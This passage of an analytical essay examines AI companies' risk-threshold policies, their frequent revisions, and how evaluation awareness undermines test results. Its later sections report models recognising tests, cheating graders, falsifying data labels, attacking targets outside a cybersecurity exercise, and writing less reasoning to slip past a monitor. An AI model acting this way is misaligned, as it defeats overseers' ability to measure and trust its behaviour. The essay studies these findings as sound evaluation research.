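Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defended it partly by describing how a binding level affects the people who assign it. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a very costly security programme or a pause, so the company had an incentive to find that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky wanted staff to be able to describe a risk candidly without triggering either one.

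He also thought the old policy had worked when its targets were difficult but achievable. The requirement to stop people from tricking models into helping with biological weapons gave many teams a shared goal, and they made real progress. He saw no realistic way to meet the security targets for the higher levels in time without a pause that might last years. He expected that if Anthropic paused alone, the public would consider it alarmist and its competitors would take advantage.

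GovAI agreed that the collective action problem is real and preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But it thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would bring scrutiny and perhaps regulation. If Anthropic instead admitted to a high risk in a Risk Report and defended the release, the reaction would probably be weaker.

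Other critics objected that people at Anthropic had presented the old policy as binding. They argued that a company has not bound itself if it can rewrite a commitment that becomes too burdensome. They also questioned the distinction between careful and careless developers, since in their view a careful company stops being careful when it decides to keep up with a careless one.

The old promise was weaker than many people believed. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, but Anthropic did not correct the widespread impression that it would pause regardless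 of what its competitors did.

The dispute shows that a level constrains a company only while the company keeps the rule attached to it and expects to face consequences for breaking it. Karnofsky's argument about incentives raises a harder problem for the claim that levels lead to action. If managers can choose a level that matches the safeguards they are ready to provide, high levels and strong safeguards will appear together even if the level never influences anyone.

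OpenAI's September announcement could fit that pattern, because the company confirmed the Critical rating the same day it declared its safeguards sufficient. But it had disclosed the possible rating more than three weeks earlier, before those safeguards were ready. This created pressure to delay the release, so a company that wanted only a convenient rating would probably have kept quiet.

Anthropic's behaviour later in the year helps to separate the effect of a reported level from the effect of an incident. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents, including Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised conduct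 in a UK AI Security Institute test.

Six months after giving up its general commitment to pause, Anthropic still stopped some training for longer than OpenAI's two weeks. An incident can evidently lead to a pause even when no rule ties pausing to a capability level. This makes it more likely that OpenAI would have paused whatever Astra's rating. The comparison is imperfect because the incidents differed and OpenAI's pause may have put pressure on Anthropic.

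### What rankings did to law schools

Law school rankings are a stronger case of a public measure changing what organisations do. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the annual rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) sets out their theory, and the book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) reports the full study. They conducted more than 200 in-depth interviews with deans, other administrators, students and others, and observed people in legal education at work.

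Espeland and Sauder use "reactivity" to mean that people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. One of the two ways they say rankings cause this is the self-fulfilling prophecy. A school may fall a few places because of a trivial difference in its figures. Good applicants then go elsewhere, and the academics whom the ranking magazine surveys about reputation may remember the lower rank. The school can end up weaker than its competitors even if they were equally good at first.

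The other is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into quantities on a single scale. One school may train lawyers for poor local communities and another may prepare graduates for large corporate firms. A ranking shows this difference only as a higher or lower position. Qualities that do not affect the score are easier to neglect.

Law schools moved money and effort towards what the magazine counted. Many spent more on scholarships for applicants with high admissions test scores. Careers staff had to track down graduates to record whether they had jobs, which left less time for advising students. Some schools also manipulated the figures by admitting students with lower scores to part-time programmes, which the magazine at first left out of its calculation, or by giving their own unemployed graduates temporary work.

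Interviews are imperfect evidence here, because a dean can blame the rankings for an unpopular decision that had other causes. Espeland and Sauder also had no unranked group for comparison, since the rankings included every accredited school. But some of the tactics are hard to explain except as responses to the rankings. Moving a student into a part-time programme because the magazine does not count scores there has little educational benefit. Such tactics are much stronger evidence that a measure redirects effort than anything available on threshold reports.

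OpenAI and Anthropic write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and assign the levels. They can also change the scale itself, as Anthropic did in February. Law schools could not, because the magazine decided what to count, so a dean who wanted a better rank had to change the school or its figures. Law schools also compete for rank, since one can rise only if another falls, whereas several AI companies can have Critical models at the same time.

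Karnofsky nevertheless describes a published standard that redirected effort much as the rankings did. Anthropic's old policy led many teams to set aside other work and concentrate on preventing a few weapons-related uses of its models. He counted this as a success but was unsure whether the goal had deserved so much of the company's attention.

This sociological explanation overlaps with Ihde's and Verbeek's, because commensuration strengthens some differences and hides others, much like the instruments Ihde describes. The explanations differ on why people act. A dean who considered the rankings meaningless still had to respond to them because applicants, employers and donors took them seriously, even if the dean's own perception of the school did not change. Similarly, OpenAI's managers could have thought the word "Critical" crude and still delayed Astra because they expected regulators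 and customers to react to the word.

Espeland and Sauder's account also explains why a company might avoid giving a model a high rating. It is difficult to describe this avoidance as something the rating invites, because the rating does not yet exist. The mediation account would have an advantage if a label changed decisions that outsiders would never learn about. A company could test this by having internal committees choose safeguards from the same evidence, some with a reported level and some without, and promising half the committees in each group that their conclusions would stay private. If the level still led to different safeguards among the private committees, fear of public reaction could not be the reason.

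## When the scale keeps changing

A thermometer's markings stay the same, so someone who checks it every morning can come to see "cold" in the number without thinking. When the figures are unfamiliar, the reader has to interpret them deliberately again, as Ihde did with Celsius. Such habits, which Ihde calls sedimentation, therefore seem to need an instrument that stays much the same. Threshold reports are less stable, because companies rewrite the definitions, replace the tests and sometimes change what a rating describes.

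### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow because the company logs every change to its policy. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers nine versions in less than three years.

| Version | In force from | What Anthropic did to the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Set the first ones, including one for models that can copy themselves and adapt |
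| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Turned the self-copying threshold into a checkpoint that called for more tests, and added a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two and added one for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Nothing (it narrowed the range of insiders that its security had to stop) |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy, with a single threshold for AI research |
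| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Reworded the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Nothing (it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a role in outside reviews) |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Reworded the AI research threshold again |

Six of the eight revisions changed at least one threshold. Five versions appeared in the 19 weeks between February and July 2026, more than in the previous 29 months. The pace then slowed, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

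The meaning of "AI Safety Level" also changed. In 2023, the term could describe either a model or a set of safeguards. From version 2.0 it described only safeguards, and since version 3.0 Anthropic has used it only for protections the company already has. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic also renamed a threshold from "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" without changing its definition. The old name emphasises the situation, while the new one emphasises a fault in the model. Researchers could use this change to test whether a label alone affects the concerns reviewers raise, but nobody appears to have done so.

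### What it means to double progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two AI research thresholds, an entry-level one that Anthropic applied to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and a higher one for dramatically speeding up AI development. *Version 3.0* (2026) replaces both with a single threshold, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

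Readers pointed out that the new wording could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which AI systems improve or that it doubles the productivity of the people who build them. Anthropic replied in April that it meant the rate of improvement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) includes a numerical example. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these amount to a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold scale-up in one year. Someone who simply doubled the nine would get 18 and set the threshold far too low. More generally, if a normal year multiplies effective scale by *g*, a year at *r* times the normal rate multiplies it by

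*g*<sup>*r*</sup>.

Doubling researchers' productivity could have a much smaller effect. Suppose AI doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency improved ninefold in a year, but the supply of chips still grew only threefold. Together they would give a 27-fold improvement, which is one and a half times the normal rate of ninefold a year, since 9<sup>1.5</sup> = 27.

The choice between the two meanings could have changed the verdict. In Anthropic's surveys about Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the median estimate was a doubling of productivity. If the threshold had concerned researchers' productivity, then by those estimates, which may be wrong, Anthropic had already reached it when it published the February policy.

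On its website, Anthropic described the April update as minor, but it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog. Models could now also meet the threshold by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also replaced the 2018 to 2024 baseline with the rate of progress it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research, a rate nobody can observe directly.

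This baseline led to the July revision. If a chip shortage would have cut progress from ninefold a year to threefold, but help from AI kept it at ninefold, progress would be twice as fast as without AI, yet no faster than before. Anthropic decided that such a case should not count, because it wants the threshold to mark when AI systems begin to speed up their own development dramatically. Progress must now also be double the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three generations of models without significant AI help. In this example, that would again require an 81-fold scale-up. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

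Such details matter most when a company is close to the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated from the unredacted version of Anthropic's August Risk Report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold scale-up instead of an 81-fold one. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

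### From helping experts to replacing one

Until May 2026, a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold if it could significantly help people such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. The weapon had to be able to cause damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

Under the new definition, the model must be able to substitute for the scarce expertise that now prevents most groups from developing such a weapon. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With the model, the team could complete the whole process from design to use. If it had only the best AI models of 2023, it would need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to do so. The damage must now be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

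It is tempting to ask whether the threshold became stricter, but the revision moved it in both directions. Two hypothetical models show this:

| What the model can do | Before 26 May | Since 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| Help an expert team significantly with a weapon far worse than COVID-19, without replacing a leading specialist | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Replace the specialist in making a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Not crossed | Crossed |

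Anthropic made the change to match the threshold more closely to the danger it was worried about. The new wording gives evaluators a more definite question, because "significantly help" could mean anything from saving a week to making the project possible. But a reader who knows only that a model has not crossed the novel-weapons threshold needs the date of the assessment to know what that result means.

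### Comparing one model with the next

Companies also change the tests behind the thresholds. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic replaced the tasks it had specified for testing autonomy before updating the policy to match. In version 2.0, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because its "most accurate tests change frequently".

OpenAI also changed its biology tests in 2026, when it assessed Astra. It retired the protein test with the stray software label, introduced three new tests for Critical capability and said it might retire two possibly saturated tests used for the High rating. Leaking or saturated tests give misleading results, so there is good reason to replace them. But every replacement breaks the series of scores that would show how fast the danger is growing.

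Scores from different system cards are not directly comparable, even when the test has the same name, unless the company confirms that it used the same questions, settings and scoring. Anthropic found that some of its early evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A later model tested with those techniques could score higher without being more capable. Changing how refusals are handled can have a similar effect, as it did on Astra's biology scores.

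Comparing verdicts is even riskier. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, which then concerned the work of one entry-level researcher. In November, it reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, but by then the question was whether models could replace the entire research staff or whether progress had doubled. A model could therefore have far exceeded the old threshold and still received the same verdict as Opus 4.6.

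Economic statisticians face a similar problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index. They often calculate the old and new versions for an overlapping period, so that users can connect the two series. AI companies could run old and new tests on the same model, or say whether an earlier model would have crossed the new threshold. This would take some staff time and would not help much when a test had become useless, but it would let readers tell a change in the model from a change in the scale.

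### Whether revision keeps readers alert

If habits need repetition, frequent revision might prevent them, and there is some evidence that it does. The April clarification began with readers who had studied the February wording closely enough to find two meanings in it. The new wording seems to have made these readers notice the scale, as Celsius did for Ihde. Anthropic's August Risk Report also included a section on what had changed since the previous report, with separate entries for the two redefined thresholds. Such a section makes it harder to forget the scale when reading the verdict.

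But revision can also make people pay less attention to the text. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz explains that he would normally examine the exact wording of such a policy more closely, but that this one was based on flexibility. His response is sensible, since the policy's author expects to use its discretion. But it also gave one of the policy's most persistent readers a reason to read it less carefully just as the wording began to change more often.

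Alternatively, people may have formed a more general habit than the theory's usual examples suggest. A traveller who moves from Fahrenheit to Celsius has to learn that water freezes at 0 instead of 32, but still checks the thermometer to see whether the roads will be icy. Evaluators could likewise learn each new definition of a threshold and keep asking whether the model has crossed it.

Events in November 2026 fit this second account. On 2 November, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* for investors ahead of its stock market flotation. Zinner quotes Anthropic's warning in the filing that it "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold. In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic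 judged, with uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold.

The two statements are consistent because the threshold can now describe the company's progress as well as a model's ability. Anthropic still reported the threshold as either met or not met. The November filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Those details would probably help an outside reader more than the verdict, but a reader used to asking only whether a model has crossed the threshold might not notice that they are missing.

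However, people may ask the yes-or-no question of whether a company has crossed a line because the rules require an answer, without having formed any habit of perception. Anthropic's policy ties plans to the threshold, so someone has to decide when those plans apply, and investors would want to know too.

To separate these possibilities, researchers could train two groups of reviewers on a series of threshold reports. One group would see the same definitions throughout, while the other would see them change several times. Both would then receive a final report in which a familiar threshold kept its name but had a new definition, with no notice of the change. The evidence in this report would include a serious danger unrelated to any threshold, and the instructions would ask for every concern, whether or not a threshold covered it. A third group, with no earlier training on thresholds, would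 see only the final evidence, without the thresholds.

If revision keeps people alert in general, reviewers used to changing definitions should be better at spotting both the new wording and the unlisted danger than reviewers used to fixed ones. If the habit is one of asking about thresholds, they should spot the new wording but miss the danger as often as reviewers trained on fixed definitions, and both groups should miss it more often than people who saw no thresholds. If all three groups found the danger equally often, there would be little reason to talk about sedimentation.

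### What the theory can say about change

Ihde usually explains change through multistability, the idea that one technology can have several meanings, but this doesn't fit most of this history. The February and May definitions of a novel-weapons threshold are different texts, so it isn't surprising that people read them differently. The wording about doubled progress fits better, because one sentence supported two readings for five weeks. But "ambiguity" describes that problem just as well as "multistability" does, and Anthropic removed the ambiguity by adding a definition.

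Olya Kudina, a philosopher of technology who has worked with Verbeek, offers a more promising account. She studies how people make sense of a technology as they take it up. People first interpret it through ideas and values they already have. Using it, or even imagining its use, can change those ideas, and they then see the technology differently. Kudina calls this loop the "hermeneutic lemniscate", after the infinity symbol (∞), because it has no natural end. She and Verbeek examined online comments about Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small display. People worked out what they meant by privacy while arguing about the glasses, so the technology helped shape the value they used to judge it.

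The Affinity Map's iterativity involved designers and readers revising the display, whereas in Kudina's account people's ideas can change even if the object does not. Anthropic's AI research threshold seems to have involved both kinds of change. The company began with a rough idea of dangerous acceleration, tried to express it as a doubling, and found cases that fit this wording but were not what it was worried about. By July it had a more exact idea of what it feared.

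But any group that writes rules goes through something similar. Legislators amend a law when an awkward case exposes a gap, and programmers correct a specification when the software does something they did not want. Discussion of hard cases is enough to explain Anthropic's revisions, and Anthropic attributes the July change to issues that came up in discussion. For now, Kudina's account mostly redescribes that process, though more accurately than multistability does.

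Kudina's account would explain more if using a threshold changed evaluators' judgements in ways that the written revisions did not. Researchers could ask new members of a review team to describe a dangerous speed-up in AI research, then ask again after they had applied the threshold for several months. They could put the same questions to colleagues who had read and discussed the definition but never used it. If only those who had applied the threshold came to think of a dangerous speed-up as a doubling, and still did when judging a case without the policy, Kudina's account would have identified an effect that careful redrafting cannot explain.

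## When the tested model responds to the test

A frontier model reads the test it is given, and the test may contain signs that it is a test. If the model behaves differently when it picks up those signs, the result may not show how it will behave in ordinary use. This is a harder problem than a cold thermometer slightly cooling a small cup of tea, because a physicist can calculate that error.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or stated suspicion, that someone is testing it. Recognition here requires only that signs of a test affect what the model writes or does, not that the model has experiences.

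Recognising a test matters more for some results than for others. When Astra broke into a well-defended browser, recognising the test could not have given it the skill to do so. A low rate of misconduct is less reliable, because a model might behave well only when it detects a test. A model could also deliberately underperform, which would make a low score poor evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability.

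### What Astra's written reasoning showed

OpenAI looked for evaluation awareness while trying to predict how Astra would behave in Codex, its coding tool. It took 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, cut off each conversation before the last turn, and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new ending. Another language model simulated the software's replies. Apollo Research used six simulated settings designed to reveal deception or sabotage.

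| Setting | Model | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The original coding sessions | Several models | 0.76% |
| Apollo's settings, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's settings, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's settings, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

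Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. Apollo compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. A model's "awareness" of a test can be wrong. In the original sessions, models suspected a test when employees were presumably using Codex for real work.

OpenAI also checked how realistic its simulation was by showing GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of runs, one original and one simulated, and asking which was real. Sol chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would have scored about 50%, so the simulation was good but left some detectable signs.

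In the simulation, a monitoring program flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's runs, compared with 73 for its predecessor, Sol, a reduction of 53%. To see whether evaluation awareness explained the improvement, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. The reduction was then about 57%. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but this check could not exclude runs in which a model detected the test without mentioning it.

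Apollo was more cautious about its own results. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra so often mentioned being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it.

A simple calculation shows why unspoken awareness matters so much here. Suppose a model detects the test in a share *a* of runs and never misbehaves in those runs. If the overall rate of misbehaviour is *m*, the rate in the remaining runs is

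*m* / (1 − *a*).

With *m* = 0.17% and *a* = 50.6%, the result is 0.34%, which is still very low. But if Astra had detected the test in 99% of runs and mentioned it in only half of those, the rate in the other 1% of runs would be 17%. This is only an illustration, because Apollo's awareness figures cover all six settings.

The UK AI Security Institute found a case in which awareness might make a model behave worse. The institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to be accidental. Language models simulated everything Astra could reach. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions excluded the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

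Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. The institute does not yet know how this affected Astra's actions and has begun further experiments to find out. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence of danger in the real world. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their real surroundings as simulated before acting, so a mistaken belief that nothing is real could itself lead to harm.

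### Awareness that models do not mention

All the percentages in the table count only awareness that a model puts into words. Anthropic has also looked for signs of it in a model's internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it produces text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these results for individual turns in its behavioural tests:

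| Signs of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated in words only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Leaving out the unclear cases, 7.6% of turns showed awareness of being tested, including 6.5% of turns in which the model didn't mention it. Someone who read only the model's words would have missed about six in seven of the turns that showed awareness. In about 29% of conversations, Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered that it might be in a test. These figures depend on a method for interpreting internal activity that may make mistakes, and nobody can apply Anthropic's ratio to Astra.

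Anthropic also studied the effects of inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. This type of experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect, because the test stays the same while the awareness changes. But inhibiting those representations might also disturb something else.

Models' unspoken awareness of being tested has already affected what companies publish. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests used extreme scenarios that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone. The model often said it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised many tests without saying so. Withholding the full results kept readers from being misled by a good score, but also from judging the results themselves. OpenAI and Apollo instead published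 Astra's results with a warning, which is more useful to readers who have time to read the warning.

Counting how often models mention being tested may become less reliable as they gain more control over their written reasoning. OpenAI told models how to write their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. In reasoning of similar length, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Astra also tends to write less reasoning. A future model could mention tests less often while still recognising them just as often, though these results do not show that Astra conceals awareness.

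In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and, in some runs, told it that a monitor could read its reasoning but not its actions. The monitor caught every successful attack in the runs without that message. When Astra received the message, it wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, although OpenAI had not asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

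This is stronger evidence than the awareness percentages that telling Astra about monitoring can change its behaviour. However, the message was so specific that Astra may have treated it as a hint to avoid the monitor. The experiment does not show that Astra would react the same way if it inferred on its own that it was being watched.

### Reasoning about the grader

Even when a model doesn't suspect a test, it can also reason about how someone will score its work. In ordinary use, a coding model might consider which automatic checks its program has to pass. OpenAI calls this "metagaming", meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. In o3 and later models, it increased during some periods of reinforcement learning and appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

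The Astra card distinguishes metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which a model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI used an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to identify oversight gaming from Astra's written reasoning. The company acknowledges that this method cannot show that the reasoning caused the behavior. A model might mention the grader and then do what it would have done anyway.

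In OpenAI's honeypot test, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the systems around its assigned task and Astra never did. Such results are hard to interpret because OpenAI had planted the forbidden target as a trap, and Astra might have behaved well because it recognised the trap. Astra's reasoning did contain a lot of metagaming, but mostly about whether the assigned task was intentionally impossible. Sol's reasoning also discussed how the trap worked, yet Sol attacked it, so recognising a trap evidently does not always make a model behave well, though it may have done so in Astra's case. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post, argues that the pattern of Astra's results fits a different explanation, in which safety training corrects one kind of misconduct after another but leaves the underlying misalignment in place. OpenAI reports that it built no training tasks specifically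 to target the honeypot test, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks.

A model's response to scoring can also make a capability measurement useless. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its score depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate about tenfold, to more than 270 hours, and discarding them made it too uncertain to use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. METR declined to treat any of these figures as a robust measurement.

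The effects can be subtler. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of being graded, without saying so, in about 24% of training runs in coding environments where cheating was a particular risk. This awareness mainly affected how the model presented its work, for example by adding hedges, and not the code. An evaluator who judged the model partly by its explanations could still be misled.

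### Models as part of the instrument

Companies now use models in many parts of their tests. In OpenAI's coding simulation, one model invented the tools' replies, another judged whether the result looked real, and a monitoring system rated misconduct. In the ExploitGym cybersecurity test, an AI judge checks that an attack used the intended flaw. OpenAI found that the public grader for another security test could not reliably trace a flaw to its source, so it added an AI agent to examine how the model reached its answer.

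AI graders are useful because nobody could read 54,218 coding sessions closely before every release, and a fixed program cannot judge whether an unusual solution is legitimate. But they make mistakes that readers of the final score cannot see. OpenAI's staff reviewed one test of whether a monitor could infer misconduct from Astra's reasoning. They found that most of the missed cases came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader, or from information the monitor lacked, though a reader who had only the score might have attributed them to hidden reasoning.

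One of OpenAI's retired biology tests shows the risk of using one model's predictions to grade another. Astra had to design DNA sequences that would bind strongly to certain proteins, and a neural network called BPNet predicted how well each design would work. Astra did better than a standard design program on 11.27% of the tasks, far below the 90% that OpenAI had treated as a warning sign. OpenAI dropped the test because a higher score would have shown only that BPNet predicted stronger binding for Astra's designs. A future model might score well by learning to reproduce BPNet's mistakes. OpenAI's new tests used unpublished laboratory measurements, which do not have that problem.

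Models can also favour their own work, which could make a new model look better than it is if a similar model graded it. Anthropic tested for one form of this bias by telling Claude models that Claude had written a transcript and checking whether this raised their ratings. *Section 4b*, a summary of that work, reports an effect of under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and a larger effect for Haiku 4.5. A small effect on this test does not rule the bias out, because a model that ignores the author's name might still prefer arguments and phrasing like its own.

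Anthropic's policy also covers the more serious possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence behind a risk assessment. Anthropic points out that once a developer's models reach the automated research threshold, AI systems might do much of the research for the assessment and be good at deceiving people and obscuring evidence. It therefore recommends that these developers carefully consider whether "much of the key evidence is suspect." Anthropic told investors in November that it had met this threshold, so the recommendation now applies to its own reports. The policy does not establish that any manipulation has occurred, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow all its recommendations for the industry.

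### Which of Ihde's relations fits?

The hermeneutic relation still describes someone who reads a threshold report. Ihde's account of the reactor control panel allows for a readable display that misleads because of a fault between the instrument and the world. But a test can mislead without that fault. The grader may correctly record what the model did, but the model may behave differently when it doesn't detect a test.

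The alterity relation, in which a person deals with a technology as another party, better fits a tester who talks to the model and tries to persuade it to break a rule, but it fits many automated tests poorly. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, Astra often asked the user for permission, and in some runs it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, so no human was dealing with the model at that moment. A researcher who later reads the transcript is again in a hermeneutic relation.

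The idea of a quasi-other is also ambiguous. It could mean that a machine *seems* like another party or that it *responds* in some of the ways another party would. The difference hardly matters for a video game, but it does for an AI model. A chatty model may seem very much like a person but behave identically in tests and in use, while a terse coding agent may seem like an ordinary tool but change its behaviour when it detects a test. Evaluators need to know whether a model responds to being tested, and their impression of the model is weak evidence of this.

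Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, puts more weight on appearance. In *You, Robot* (2011), he argues that how people talk about and to robots helps shape the relationship between them. The same argument applies to the names used in threshold reports. OpenAI used to call one of its measures "undermining evaluation validity" and now calls it "oversight gaming". The old name describes a problem with a test, while the new one suggests a player trying to win. Researchers could give reviewers the same transcripts under each name and see whether the new one makes them more suspicious of the model. Any difference would show how the name affects reviewers, but not whether the model had responded to the test.

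Verbeek's concept of composite intentionality can include an AI grader. In his schema, human → (technology → world), the second arrow represents what an instrument selects, and a grader selects features such as signs of deception. People can usually work out what a thermometer responds to from its design, but they have to compare an AI grader's judgements with human ones to find out what it responds to, because its instructions may not accurately describe its behaviour.

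The schema has no arrow from the world back to the instrument. One could add it:

human → (instrument ⇄ model)

The extra arrow means that features of the test affect the model's behaviour, which then affects the reading. This can happen even if the model has no point of view. When the evaluator uses a model similar to the one being tested, the two may also share weaknesses, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two unrelated instruments.

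In *Intentionality gap and preter-intentionality in generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Roberto Redaelli considers what this kind of technological directedness means for responsibility. He argues that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to explain, their behaviour becomes harder to trace to what developers or users intended. He calls this behaviour "preter-intentional" because it incorporates human intentions but goes beyond them. Evaluation awareness fits this description fairly well. OpenAI intended to train models that solve problems, and some of them began to reason more about graders.

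The gap is narrower for the report itself. People chose the grader, decided how much of its work to check and approved the wording of the result. They are responsible for those decisions even if nobody intended the model's reaction. Redaelli's concept helps explain how a model can react in ways nobody planned, but it does not excuse a company that reports a low rate of misconduct without mentioning a reaction it knows about.

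### A proposal to study how AI feels to its users

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying how people experience AI as well as how it performs. "AI phenomenology" here refers to users' experiences, not the AI's. The method builds on Ihde and Verbeek but relies more on long studies and interviews.

In one study, 22 people talked for a month to a chatbot called Day. They then reviewed their own conversations, read excerpts from other people's, and saw how Day worked, including its stored memories and programmed conversational goals. Eleven participants had thought Day had its own agenda, and some participants had felt guilty for teasing it. After the explanation, everyone understood the chatbot differently, but they kept using phrases such as "Day wanted depth".

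Yun and colleagues describe Day as shifting between an alterity relation and an embodiment relation, in which a person acts through a technology. This supports the complaint that a single label is too rigid. They go further and treat feelings such as guilt as evidence that "something genuinely relational had taken place". The feelings were real, but people can also feel guilty about abandoning a toy. Day did have programmed goals, so the participants who suspected an agenda were partly right.

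In a second study, which bears more directly on AI graders, Day inferred participants' values from their conversations. Five of the 20 participants preferred its profile of them to the one based on their questionnaire answers. Some found its explanations so persuasive that they immediately changed their view of themselves. Reviewers might likewise accept a grader's rating because it comes with a fluent explanation.

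Researchers might use the method with evaluators by asking them to judge a transcript, then showing them other reviewers' judgements, and finally revealing which replies a simulator invented and how the AI grader reached its score. This would show how the evaluators' view of the model changed as they learned more about the instrument. It could not show whether the model had detected the test, because that requires experiments on the model.

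### People react to measurement too

Ihde's defenders can fairly answer that AI models are not the first things to react to being measured. Some patients' blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it, so doctors lend them a cuff to wear at home. Law schools changed their admissions because of rankings. Machines can also react to tests. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls. Researchers had measured the cars' exhaust on the road and found that it was dirtier than in the laboratory.

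These cases show that a theory of instruments can still apply when the object being measured reacts to the measurement. They also suggest the same remedy, which is to check behaviour during ordinary use, where it matters. Postphenomenologists would have to describe the object's reaction as well as the reader's interpretation, but they could keep the idea that an instrument affects what people notice.

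Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the test, so investigators could look for the instructions and ask who had approved them, but nobody wrote a comparable rule for Astra. Companies also train models on tasks that software or other models grade, so the training that makes models more capable may also teach them to react to grading. Schools can have a similar effect on pupils, but pupils don't usually help mark the next year's exams, whereas models can help grade later models.

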